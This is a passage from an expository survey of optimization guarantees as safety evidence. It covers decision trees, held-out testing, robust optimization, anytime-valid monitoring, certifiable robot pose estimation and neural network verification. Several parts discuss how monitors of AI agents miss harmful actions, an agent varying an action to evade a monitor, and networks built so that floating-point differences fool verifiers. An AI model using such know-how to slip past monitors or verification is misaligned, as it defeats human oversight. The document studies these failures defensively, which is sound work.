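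Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal and greedy trees on artificial data from known trees, with some of the labels flipped at random. The tuned optimal trees were more accurate than the greedy ones at every noise level. Many researchers had expected optimal trees to be more sensitive to noise, because a thorough search has more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data. When the true rule was a straight line instead of a tree, CART without a depth limit was more accurate at low noise but needed much larger trees.

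They also tested the idea that greedy trees catch up as the data grow. On artificial data from trees of depth 3, CART limited to the same depth levelled off at 98% accuracy after about 1,000 examples, while the optimal trees reached 100%. Babbar and colleagues prove that the difference is far larger on some data distributions, where greedy trees do hardly better than guessing and trees from a search that looks several questions ahead are almost always right.

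Later studies report similar results. In tests on artificial data, *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) finds that optimal trees do well on new data even when the data are scarce and noisy. ConTree's optimal trees were more accurate than CART's at depth 2, but CART's were more accurate when allowed one more question. Upadhya and Cohen tuned every method and report that their exact method was 1.0% more accurate on test data than the runner-up.

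Exact fitting often improves accuracy by a point or two at a given tree size. The improvement comes from finding a better tree, and proving afterwards that the tree is optimal doesn't change its accuracy. The solver also has to find that tree in the time available, which ConTree often failed to do within ten minutes at depth 6.

### Held-out data

The simplest remedy for the optimizer's curse is to test the chosen model on data not used to choose it. With 2,000 fresh cases, the observed error rate is within 3.0 points of the true one with 95% confidence, however many models the solver compared. An auditor also needs this error rate to check a model against a safety threshold. A monitor that misses 8% of the fresh cases passes a 12% threshold, whether or not it is the best monitor available.

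The guarantee requires that the fresh data play no part in choosing or adjusting the model. If the developer tests ten models on the same 2,000 cases and reports the best result, the limit rises to 3.9 points. If the developer keeps adjusting the model in response to the test results, it is hard to count how many models were compared.

Holding data back also leaves less for fitting. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) compares several ways to address this. Five-part cross-validation uses all the data in turn, but each round fits on only four fifths of them, so it tends to make the decision look worse than it is. Leaving out one example at a time nearly removes this bias but requires a new optimization for every example. The paper's own method calculates an approximate correction from a single optimization, but the user has to know the mathematical form of the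 cost. In a test on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, the plain sample average understated the true cost, five-part cross-validation overstated it, and the paper's correction came close enough to identify the best setting.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Held-out data from before deployment cannot reveal a shift that happens afterwards. Distributionally robust optimization prepares for one by specifying a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible distributions, the ambiguity set, and choosing the decision that does best under the worst of them:

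$$\min_x \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P f(x,\xi).$$

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

Suppose two monitors have different weaknesses. Monitor 1 misses 2% of harmful deletions and 30% of harmful access changes, and monitor 2 misses 6% and 10%. Their overall miss rates depend on the share of access changes:

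| Share of access changes | Monitor 1 misses | Monitor 2 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the training data | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 8.0% |

A solver that minimizes training error picks monitor 1. If the ambiguity set allows any share up to 30%, the robust choice is monitor 2, with a guaranteed miss rate of at most 7.2%. But if the share is 50% in deployment, monitor 2 misses 8%. The guarantee fails because the true distribution is outside the set, even though the solution to the robust problem is correct.

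*Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes why the size of the set is hard to choose. A small set may not contain the true distribution, and then the worst case in the set no longer limits the true cost. Making the set too large keeps the limit valid but can put it far above the true cost.

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain why a set of distributions may have to be large to contain the true one. One popular set contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the sample. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the set to contain the true distribution with a given confidence, its radius can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is now the number of measurements per case. With ten measurements,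 halving the radius requires about 1,000 times as much data.

Sets based on KL divergence have a different problem. The sample consists of separate points, so no continuous distribution is at a finite KL distance from it. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures to avoid this. They also note that a smaller set can sometimes give a valid limit on cost without containing the true distribution, though this usually requires conditions on the complexity of the class of decisions.

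All these calculations concern sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. They don't show how much an agent's behaviour will change next year, so someone has to judge how much to allow for that change.

### Anytime-valid monitoring after deployment

The remaining option is to keep checking after deployment, but repeated checks create their own selection effect. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the number of cases was fixed in advance. If a developer checks the result after every case and stops when it is favourable, the interval at that point is wrong more than 5% of the time. As with the ten monitors, the developer is selecting a lucky result, in this case by choosing when to stop.

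Statisticians call a method "anytime-valid" if its guarantee survives such repeated checks. This use of the word is separate from anytime algorithms. An anytime-valid method has a limited chance of ever giving a false result, however often people look and whenever they stop. (A solver's proven bound also holds whenever someone looks at it, and without any chance of error if the solver works correctly.)

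The basic tool is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that all contain the true value $\theta$ with high probability:

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one. It divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ the share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval of

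$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

around the observed average $\hat\theta_n$. Here are the margins at 95% confidence:

| Cases so far | Margin for a single planned check | Margin for unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 25.9 points |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

The paper applies this to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Researchers test a claim about a model's internal mechanism by intervening on the mechanism and checking the effect. They often look at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions. A confidence sequence lets them stop as soon as the interval supports the claim.

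*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses confidence sequences to monitor a system while it runs. The monitor scores each prediction against what the environment then does. The expected score can change over time, so the intervals track the average expected score so far instead of one fixed value. A long good record can therefore hide a recent decline for a while.

Other methods test directly for a change in the data. *WATCH* (2025) monitors deployed AI systems by betting imaginary money that new cases will differ from the old ones. The monitor starts with one unit. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence of a change, no matter how often anyone has checked.

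Some changes in the data are harmless, so *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes methods that react to any change from those that react only when performance gets worse. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a narrower test for models that predict loan defaults, which checks whether the model still separates riskier loans from safer ones correctly. The test ignores a rise in defaults that affects all loans equally on the model's scale, so a lender who also needs to know about such a rise has to monitor it separately.

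Monitoring takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose a safety case allows a monitor to miss up to 15% of harmful actions, and the monitor misses 20% from its first day. With the simple confidence sequence above, the whole interval lies above 15% only after about 4,200 harmful actions, of which the monitor has missed about 840. More efficient sequences need fewer cases, but all of them require the developer to know which actions were harmful. A lender learns the outcome of a loan when the borrower repays or defaults, but the developer can count a missed harmful action only if someone discovers it another way.

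## When the optimal estimate is far from the truth: robot perception

A robot that picks up a cereal box estimates the box's position and orientation from points measured by its sensors, many of which can be misleading. Researchers in robot perception have built solvers that prove such estimates optimal, but they treat whether an optimal estimate is close to the truth as a separate question.

### Estimating a pose from unreliable matches

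Suppose the robot has a 3D model of the cereal box and a depth camera's scan of a kitchen. Software pairs points on the model with points in the scan that have similar surroundings. The robot then looks for the pose, a rotation $R$ and a translation $t$, that moves each model point $a_i$ onto its partner $b_i$. If all the matches are right, a simple formula gives the pose with the smallest total squared error. A single wrong match can ruin that result, and usually most of the matches are wrong. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) reports tests of the algorithm of the same name on eight real scenes with about 525 matches each. By the algorithm's own estimate, only 6.5% of the matches were right.

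TEASER therefore minimizes a cost with a cap on each match:

$$\sum_i \min\left(\frac{\lVert b_i - Ra_i - t\rVert^2}{\beta^2},\; 1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the largest error expected of a correct match. (The full version also estimates a scale.) A match that misses by more than $\beta$ costs 1, whether it misses by a centimetre or a metre, so bad matches can't drag the estimate towards them. But the solver now has to work out which matches to ignore, which makes the problem NP-hard.

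The usual heuristic, RANSAC, repeatedly computes a pose from a few randomly chosen matches and keeps the pose that the most matches agree with. It can return a badly wrong pose without warning. Yang and colleagues wanted a certifiable algorithm instead, which either returns a solution with a proof of its quality, such as a proof of optimality or a bound on the optimality gap, or declares failure. It may fail on problems that another program could solve, but it must never certify a false claim. *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Yang and Carlone, 2022) adds that the algorithm must run in polynomial time and find the optimum in common cases.

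### How a semidefinite relaxation supplies the proof

TEASER first estimates the scale by comparing distances between points, which rotation and translation don't affect. It then keeps the largest group of matches in which every pair is consistent with that scale. Next it estimates the rotation, which is the hard step, and finally the translation. The scale and each coordinate of the translation are single numbers, which TEASER can find exactly by trying every possible set of agreeing measurements.

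We can write a rotation as a list $q$ of four numbers. For each measurement $k$, let $\theta_k$ be 1 if the solver keeps it and −1 if the solver ignores it. If we join $q, \theta_1 q, \dots, \theta_K q$ into one vector $x$, the cost becomes a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of $x$. The matrix $Z = xx^{\mathsf T}$ contains these products, so the cost is linear in $Z$.

A matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^{\mathsf T}Zv \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. It also has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition makes the problem hard. The semidefinite relaxation drops this condition, leaving a semidefinite program that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

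The relaxation can be loose. In Max-Cut on three nodes that are all linked to each other, any division into two groups has at most two links between the groups, but the relaxation gives 2.25. Its solution matrix has rank 2, so it doesn't correspond to any division.

If the relaxation's solution has rank 1, it corresponds to an actual rotation, and no other rotation has a lower cost. Yang and colleagues report that the solution always had rank 1 in their experiments. They can't fully explain why, but users don't need an explanation, because they can check the rank after each run.

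Solving the relaxation for 100 measurements took about 20 minutes. A faster version, TEASER++, finds a rotation with a heuristic and then searches for a proof that it is optimal, which took a little over a second on average for problems of that size. If the search stops early, it still gives a valid bound on the suboptimality gap, so the search is itself an anytime algorithm. The proof covers only the rotation step, and only for the matches that TEASER++ has not already discarded.

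### Results on simulated and real scans

In simulations with a known scale and 1,000 matches, both versions of TEASER found accurate poses even when 99% of the matches were wrong. RANSAC tolerated 98% with a full minute to run, but TEASER++ was far faster. With an unknown scale and 100 matches, both versions failed when 90% were wrong.

Yang and colleagues also tested the proofs on simulated rotation problems. TEASER++ certified every rotation that was within one degree of the truth and rejected all the others, so optimality was a reliable sign of correctness in this test. Because the wrong measurements were random, they rarely agreed with one another.

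Errors in real scans can be systematic. On pairs of overlapping scans of indoor scenes, certified alignments were correct more often than TEASER++'s alignments overall, but some were wrong by about 90 or 180 degrees. In a hotel shower with a nearly symmetrical layout, only three matches supported the true alignment, while 57 supported one turned by 180 degrees. TEASER++ kept the larger group and returned the wrong alignment. A solver that handled the whole problem at once would almost certainly have returned the same alignment, since 57 agreeing matches lower the objective function much more than three.

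### Six wrong measurements out of ten

The same thing can happen with a single unknown number. Suppose a delivery robot moves 2 metres forward and estimates that distance by tracking ten points with its camera. Four points are on a wall and give readings of 2 metres. The other six are on a lorry ahead that has also moved 2 metres forward. The distance to the lorry hasn't changed, so these points give readings of 0. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, describes large moving objects as a common cause of such errors.

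With a tolerance of 10 cm, the capped costs are:

| Estimate | Readings within 10 cm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 6 | 4 |
| 2 m (the truth) | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 m (the average reading) | 0 | 10 |

No estimate can be within 10 cm of both 0 and 2 metres, so at least four readings cost 1 each whatever the estimate, and the total cost is at least 4. An estimate of 0 costs exactly 4, so it is optimal, and the robot concludes that it is standing still. More computing time wouldn't help, because the gap is already zero. If the search had been stopped when its best estimate so far was 2 metres, it could have returned the correct estimate with a gap of 33%.

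### Estimation contracts

An estimation contract is a set of conditions on the input under which an estimate is provably close to the truth. The simplest one that Carlone proves is for consensus maximization, which looks for the estimate that agrees with as many measurements as possible to within a tolerance $c$. Suppose there are $n$ measurements, each a linear function of the unknown plus an error, and that $d$ of them are normally enough to determine the unknown (one for a distance, three for a rotation). The theorem assumes that:

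- every correct measurement has an error of at most $c$;
- at least $(n+d)/2$ of the measurements are correct;
- any $d$ correct measurements determine the unknown uniquely.

If $m$ measurements are correct, then for any whole number $k$ from $d$ to $2m-n$, the optimal estimate $\hat x$ and the truth $x^\circ$ satisfy

$$\lVert \hat x - x^\circ\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,c}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how tightly the least informative group of $k$ accepted measurements constrains the unknown. (Formally, it is the smallest singular value of the matrix that relates the unknown to those measurements.)

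The delivery robot example shows how the proof works. Suppose six of the ten readings are correct. The truth agrees with those six, so the optimal estimate must also agree with at least six. Any two sets of six readings out of ten share at least two. Both the truth and the estimate are within 10 cm of any shared reading, so they are within 20 cm of each other. In the lorry example, only four readings are correct, and the estimate agrees with the other six.

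The contract for the capped cost requires more correct measurements, because that cost also counts small errors. If every correct measurement is off by 5 cm, eight of the ten must be correct.

The robot can check some of these conditions while it is running:

| Condition | Can the robot check it? |
|---|---|
| The estimate is optimal | Yes, with a certificate |
| Any $d$ correct measurements determine the unknown | Yes, by testing every group of $d$ measurements, right or wrong |
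| Correct measurements have errors of at most $c$ | No, though tests of the sensor beforehand can support it |
| At least $(n+d)/2$ measurements are correct | No |

Only the last condition fails in the lorry example. Suppose instead that the robot is standing still, six of the points are on a wall, and four are on a van that has backed 2 metres towards the robot. The ten readings are the same as before, but now 0 is correct. Any program that receives only these readings must treat both situations alike, however well it optimizes. To tell them apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as readings from a wheel sensor.

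Similarities among the wrong measurements can matter more than their number. Yang and colleagues prove contracts for TEASER in the ideal case where correct matches have no error. If the wrong matches are random, three correct ones can be enough, however many wrong ones there are. If an adversary chooses the wrong matches, the correct ones must outnumber them by at least three. Both contracts also require a valid rotation certificate and a perfect fit to the matches that TEASER keeps.

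Even when a contract applies, the guaranteed accuracy may be poor. With noisy measurements and the 5 cm tolerance that Yang and colleagues used for the indoor scans, their contract limits the translation error to 71 cm. They counted an alignment as correct only if this error was below 30 cm. Carlone found a similar problem in simulated rotation estimates from 50 measurements. The actual errors stayed below one degree, but the bound that a robot could compute in a few seconds exceeded the limit that holds for any two rotations. A much tighter bound required knowing which measurements were correct, which is possible only in simulation.

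If most measurements may be wrong, a program can return a list of estimates instead of one. Carlone adapts a theorem showing that at least one estimate on the list is probably close to the truth if the correct measurements are varied enough and their share is known. If 40% are correct, a list of 25 estimates contains a good one with a probability of at least 99.6%. For the delivery robot, such a list should include both 0 and 2 metres, but the robot would need another method to choose between them.

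Speed is another obstacle. Yang and Carlone extended the approach to six perception problems and tested it on real data that included images of vehicles. Their relaxations stayed exact with as many as 60% to 90% of the measurements wrong, depending on the problem, but they described their solver as "still being far from real-time".

### Two certificates for an object's pose

An optimality proof also does not rule out errors made before the solver starts. In many systems, a neural network first locates points on an object, such as the corners of a laptop. If it puts them in the wrong places, the solver can return the provably best pose for the wrong points. *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2023) therefore compares the final pose with the original scan.

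Their argument uses the set of all poses that could have produced the scan. The true pose is in this set. If the estimate is too, and no two poses in the set are more than a small distance apart, then the estimate must be within that distance of the truth. This leads to two certificates:

- **Observable correctness** means that the estimate is in the set. The program, C-3PO, checks that every scanned point is close to the surface of the object's 3D model in the estimated pose.
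- **Non-degeneracy** means that the set is small. C-3PO checks that the scan includes enough distinctive parts of the object to determine its pose.

Suppose the scan of a mug misses the handle. Many rotations of the mug then fit the scan equally well, so a wrong estimate can pass the first check. It should fail the second check, because no scanned points are near the handle.

In tests on simulated scans of six objects, the network initially performed very badly because its training data looked different from the scans. Talak and colleagues then retrained it on its own outputs, using only those that passed the first check. After retraining, 80% of its estimates for a car, 98% for a table and 100% for the other four objects were accurate to within 5% of the object's size. For all six objects, every estimate that passed both checks was accurate.

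The theorem behind the certificates assumes that sensor errors are bounded and that the scan shows the object that the 3D model represents. It also assumes that the distinctive parts used in the second check are enough to determine the pose. Talak and colleagues chose these parts by hand and tested the choice in experiments, because it would be hard to prove that the parts are enough.

The same two checks apply to the delivery robot. If at least four of its ten readings are assumed to be correct, both 0 and 2 metres are possible, so the second check fails and shows that the robot needs more information. If at least six are assumed to be correct, only values within 10 cm of 0 are possible, and the estimate of 0 passes both checks even though the robot has moved 2 metres. Solving the problem again can't show which assumption is right. That depends on how often moving objects fill the camera's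 view, which someone has to study in the places where the robot works.

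## Bounds placed on the safety property itself

A solver's bound is strongest as evidence of safety when it bounds the risk or the safety margin itself. A proven worst case that meets the safety threshold then shows that the requirement is met, without a separate argument that a good score implies a safe outcome. The proof still applies only to the model, input data and arithmetic that the solver used.

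### Neural network verification

Neural network verification tries to prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. A common example is an image classifier, which scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, describe the task as a minimization. The verifier starts from one image and considers every altered image that can be made by changing each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The margin of an altered image is the score of the class picked for the original image minus the highest score of any other class. The verifier minimizes this margin over all the altered images. If the minimum is above zero, every altered image gets the same label as the original. If it is below zero, the image that attains it is a counterexample.

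This is the three-case threshold rule with a threshold of zero, so any positive lower bound proves the property.

Suppose a monitor flags an agent's action whenever $f(x) > 0$, where

$$f(x) = 1.5 + \max(0,x) - \max(0,2x)$$

and $x$ is some feature of a harmful action that the agent can vary between −1 and 1. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. If $f$ is positive on the whole range, the monitor flags every version of the action.

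The crudest method bounds each term separately. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 2, so $f(x) \ge 1.5 + 0 - 2 = -0.5$. This bound is correct but inconclusive. It is loose because the two extremes never occur together: the first ReLU is 0 only when $x \le 0$, and the second is 2 only when $x = 1$.

Branch and bound splits the range at 0:

- For $x \le 0$, both ReLUs are 0, so $f(x) = 1.5$.
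- For $x \ge 0$, $f(x) = 1.5 + x - 2x = 1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5.

The monitor's score is therefore never below 0.5, which proves the property. The split helps because each ReLU is a straight line on either side of 0, so the verifier can combine $x$ and $-2x$ before bounding them. If it kept bounding the terms separately, it would still get −0.5 on the right half and would have to split further. With pieces of width $w$, the lowest bound would be $0.5 - w$, so pieces of width 0.25 are enough to prove the property.

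A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reviews the main designs. The fastest verifiers compute bounds layer by layer, which is sound but may be inconclusive, as the crude method was. Others translate the network into a mixed-integer program for a solver such as Gurobi, or combine fast bounds with branch and bound, often on graphics processors. Complete verification is NP-complete, and a network with 100 ReLUs whose inputs could each be positive or negative has up to $2^{100}$ cases.

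Researchers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest round the organizers again ran every tool on standard hardware, with the networks and properties in standard file formats. These verifiers therefore handle a fixed network and a property written as conditions on its inputs and outputs. They could check that a monitor flags every harmful action only if someone could describe all harmful actions in terms of the monitor's inputs.

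For image classifiers, a proof usually covers small changes to one image. It also takes the network's own label as the reference. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture.

### Why a proof can fail for the deployed program

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors depend on the order of operations. A calculator that keeps three digits gets 0 for (1,000 + 1) − 1,000, because it rounds 1,001 to 1,000. It gets the correct answer, 1, for (1,000 − 1,000) + 1. Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The order can also change from run to run on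 some systems.

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's claims about an ordinary trained network. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi, with several standard ways of running the same network. For each one, they found images that MIPVerify had declared robust but that the network labeled differently after a slight alteration. The margins in these cases were tiny. Jia and Rinard also proved that such margins are unavoidable for any continuous network that is robust on some image of a class and doesn't assign every image to that class. For any positive number, however small, some image has a minimum margin that is positive but smaller than that number, and rounding can eliminate a margin that small.

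A margin of 0.5 would normally leave ample room for rounding errors, but not if an untrusted party supplied the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that work normally at one numerical precision, or with one order of operations, and malfunction with another. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations on four such networks, and every configuration failed on at least two.

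Using exact arithmetic for verification, as SCIP's exact mode does for optimization, would not solve this problem. It would make the proof about the real-number network more reliable, but the deployed network computes a different function.

Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the floating-point arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. According to Szász and colleagues, the layer-by-layer bounds are valid for the deployed program if they follow its exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations, and if none of these vary. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst possible order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find. A developer who cites such a proof in an assurance argument should therefore state which hardware and software it covers, and repeat the verification after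 any update that changes the arithmetic.

### An anytime algorithm for prioritized risks

Verification usually concerns one property at a time, but a self-driving car has to meet several requirements that may conflict. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives an anytime algorithm for this situation. A rulebook ranks the requirements, so that avoiding a collision, for instance, takes priority over keeping a three-second distance from other cars. Each rule $i$ also has a risk measure and a threshold $\gamma_i$. If $q_i(\pi)$ is the risk of policy $\pi$ under that rule, the excess risk is

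$$e_i(\pi) = \max(0,\; q_i(\pi) - \gamma_i).$$

The algorithm first searches for the policies with the lowest excess on the top rule, then among those for the ones with the lowest excess on the next rule, and so on. Once a policy meets the collision threshold, lowering its collision risk further does not reduce its excess, so the search can improve on the other rules instead. The threshold is part of the objective here, whereas the overseer in the review problem had to apply it separately.

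#### Bounding the risk of a whole box

A policy in this method is a list of numbers, and the algorithm searches a box of such lists. It can calculate the risk of any one policy, for instance by simulation, but has no formula for the risk. To say anything about the policies in between, it needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the risk can change per unit of distance between policies. If $c$ is the centre of a box and no policy in the box is further than $R$ from it, then every policy $\pi$ in the box satisfies

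$$q(c) - LR \;\le\; q(\pi) \;\le\; q(c) + LR.$$

For example, let the risk at the centre be 0.02, the radius 0.04 and the threshold 0.05. If $L$ is 0.5, no policy in the box has a risk above 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, so the whole box passes after one evaluation. If $L$ is 1, the upper limit is 0.06 and the box fails the test. Its policies may still all be acceptable, so the algorithm cuts the box in half and evaluates the two new centres.

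The example also shows that the certificate depends heavily on $L$. If the true constant is 1 and the user enters 0.5, the algorithm certifies a box that may contain a policy with a risk of 0.06.

Until a policy meets the threshold, the algorithm prunes boxes as in ordinary branch and bound. After that, it discards boxes whose risk is certain to exceed the threshold and keeps splitting those still undecided. It always splits the widest box, to rule out large regions quickly.

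If time runs out, the algorithm returns its best policy with a gap for each rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that these gaps are valid for any finite amount of computation. For each rule, the policy's excess is above the lowest value achievable by at most that rule's gap, considering only policies that the higher-priority rules have not eliminated. With further assumptions about how the algorithm samples policies, the gaps shrink to zero. This can take a long time when a policy consists of many numbers. For example, halving every side of an eight-dimensional box produces 256 smaller boxes.

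#### Merging onto a highway

Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated car that has five seconds to merge between two others. Eight numbers determine the car's path. The other drivers vary, and some react late or not at all. For the first three rules, the risk is an average over the worst 5% of cases (for collisions) or the worst 10% (for the other two).

| Rule, from highest priority | Threshold | Excess of the starting policy | Excess of the final policy |
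|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with another car | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the car behind | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shortfall from a three-second headway | 2.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The algorithm had 50 milliseconds and found its final policy within 22. These times leave out the roughly 370 risk calculations that a run needed. Each calculation involving other cars used 200 simulated scenarios. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, which would add an error that the gaps don't yet include.

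The collision rule took almost no time to process because the first bound certified the entire box of policies. The box has a radius of about 13 metres and the threshold is 0.015 metres, so the Lipschitz constant must have been below about 0.0012. At that value, shifting the path's control points by a metre changes the collision risk by at most about 1.2 millimetres. This may well be true, since the other cars start 35 and 45 metres away. But Wongpiromsarn estimated the constant by measuring how steeply the risk changed between random pairs of policies, taking the largest value and multiplying it by a safety factor. If the sample missed a steep region, the certificate could be false. In a separate test with a known formula, calculus gave a constant of at most 10.31, so the user could safely enter 11.

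The claim that the final policy meets the collision threshold depends on the 200 scenarios but not on the constant, because the simulation evaluated that policy directly. The algorithm used the same scenarios to choose the policy, so the optimizer's curse applies, and the gaps don't account for this sampling error either.

The thresholds also matter. The worst 5% of 200 scenarios is ten scenarios. If a policy hit another car in one of those ten, with an overlap of 0.15 metres, and avoided a collision in the other nine, its average overlap would be 0.015 metres and it would satisfy the collision rule. Similarly, a two-second shortfall from a three-second headway leaves one second.

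### What three other methods promise at interruption

In work on learning and planning, "anytime" can refer to rather different guarantees. Here are three methods and the premises each guarantee needs.

| Method | What the user has at interruption | Strength of the guarantee | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime safe reinforcement learning | A policy that meets a safety constraint, with no limit on its distance from the best one | A chosen probability for each update | Bounded rewards and costs; a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters; a safe or nearly safe start; enough independent trial runs per update |
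| Planning under partial observation | An action, with upper and lower limits on the best achievable expected reward | Certain | Finitely many states, actions and observations; correct probabilities for all of them; bounded rewards |
| Sampled gap bounds | The best solution sampled, with an estimated limit on its gap | A confidence level | Bounded costs; independent, uniform samples; a correct guess about how common certain solutions are |

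#### Keeping every policy safe during learning

During reinforcement learning, an unsafe intermediate policy can cause harm before training ends. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés limit each update so that a safe policy leads to another safe policy. Let $V(\theta)$ be the expected total safety cost of a policy with parameters $\theta$, where later costs count slightly less and the policy counts as safe if $V(\theta) \le 0$. The method allows a change $\Delta$ in the parameters only if

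$$\alpha h V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2h} \;\le\; 0,$$

where $\nabla V$ is the slope of the cost, and $h$ and $\alpha$ are settings that control the size of the step. If the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the new cost is at most $V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)\cdot\Delta + L\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2$. As long as $h$ is below $1/L$, the condition then gives

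$$V(\theta+\Delta) \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)\,V(\theta).$$

One update can therefore use up at most a fraction $\alpha h$ of the remaining safety margin. That fraction was a half in the first experiment.

The program has to estimate $V$ and its slope from trial runs, so the guarantee is probabilistic. With enough trial runs, the next policy is safe with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$ for any chosen $\delta$. The chances of failure add up over training, so keeping the total below 5% over 1,500 updates requires a $\delta$ of about one in 60,000. The required number of trial runs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so a $\delta$ this small requires fewer extra runs than it might seem.

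Mestres and colleagues used a new method to train a simulated robot to reach a target without hitting any of five obstacles. By their estimates, 99.96% of the policies during training met the constraint. The figure for an older method was 27% or 85%, depending on a setting the user must choose at the start, and for another it was 99.88%. With a second robot, the new method started from a random and typically unsafe policy but recovered, and 99.83% of its policies met the constraint.

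Meeting the constraint gives only a weak guarantee of safety. The researchers designed the cost so that, if later costs counted fully, a policy that met the constraint would avoid all obstacles with a probability above $1-\beta T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ is a setting. For the first robot, $\beta$ was 0.01 and $T$ was 50, so the guaranteed probability is only 50%. For the second robot, $\beta$ was 0.05, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. The robots may have hit obstacles far less often than these bounds allow, but meeting the constraint doesn't prove that they did.

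#### Planning with an incomplete view

A robot often cannot observe its situation directly and has to plan with probabilities. The number of possible futures grows so quickly that planners explore only some of them. Popular planners either guarantee a good plan only in the limit of unlimited time, or give a bound that holds with some probability. Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, derive limits that are certain. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of such problems.)

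The planner bounds each action's expected reward by assuming the best and the worst about every unexplored future. Suppose the total reward of any future lies between −10 and 10, and one action's explored futures have a total probability of 0.9 and contribute 6 to its expected reward. The remaining 0.1 can then contribute between −1 and 1, so the expected reward is between 5 and 7. If another action can achieve at most 4.5, the planner can permanently discard it. Once one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, the planner has proved that this action is optimal and can stop.

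In short planning problems, choosing actions by these limits often improved results. In a standard test where an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, the average reward rose from 2.18 to 3.01 with one planner and from 2.82 to 3.74 with another. On a much larger problem, a game of laser tag, the limits were too loose to help. In another problem, where a robot had to reach a goal, a version that also used the limits to guide exploration earned less than the original planner (61 against 68). That version spends time on best and worst cases that a less cautious planner would ignore.

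These bounds apply to expected reward, which can be high even when an action risks a rare disaster. Suppose one action always earns 10. Another earns 12 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the robot, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The second action has the higher expected reward, about 11, so a planner could prove it optimal.

A designer can use the same method to bound safety by setting the reward to −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of a plan is then minus its crash probability. If the planner has explored futures with a total probability of 0.999, and the ones that end in a crash have a total probability of 0.002, the true crash probability is between 0.002 and 0.003. The plan therefore meets a safety threshold of 0.005, provided that the probabilities in the model are correct, though for a real robot they are usually estimates.

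#### Gap bounds from random samples

If a problem is too irregular for any of these methods, a user can try random solutions and keep the best. With 300 independent samples, the chance that at least one is among the best 1% of all solutions is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This gives the solution's rank but not its distance from the optimum. *Bounding Optimality Gaps for Non-Convex Optimization Problems* (Akella and Ames, 2023) uses a second sample to estimate that distance.

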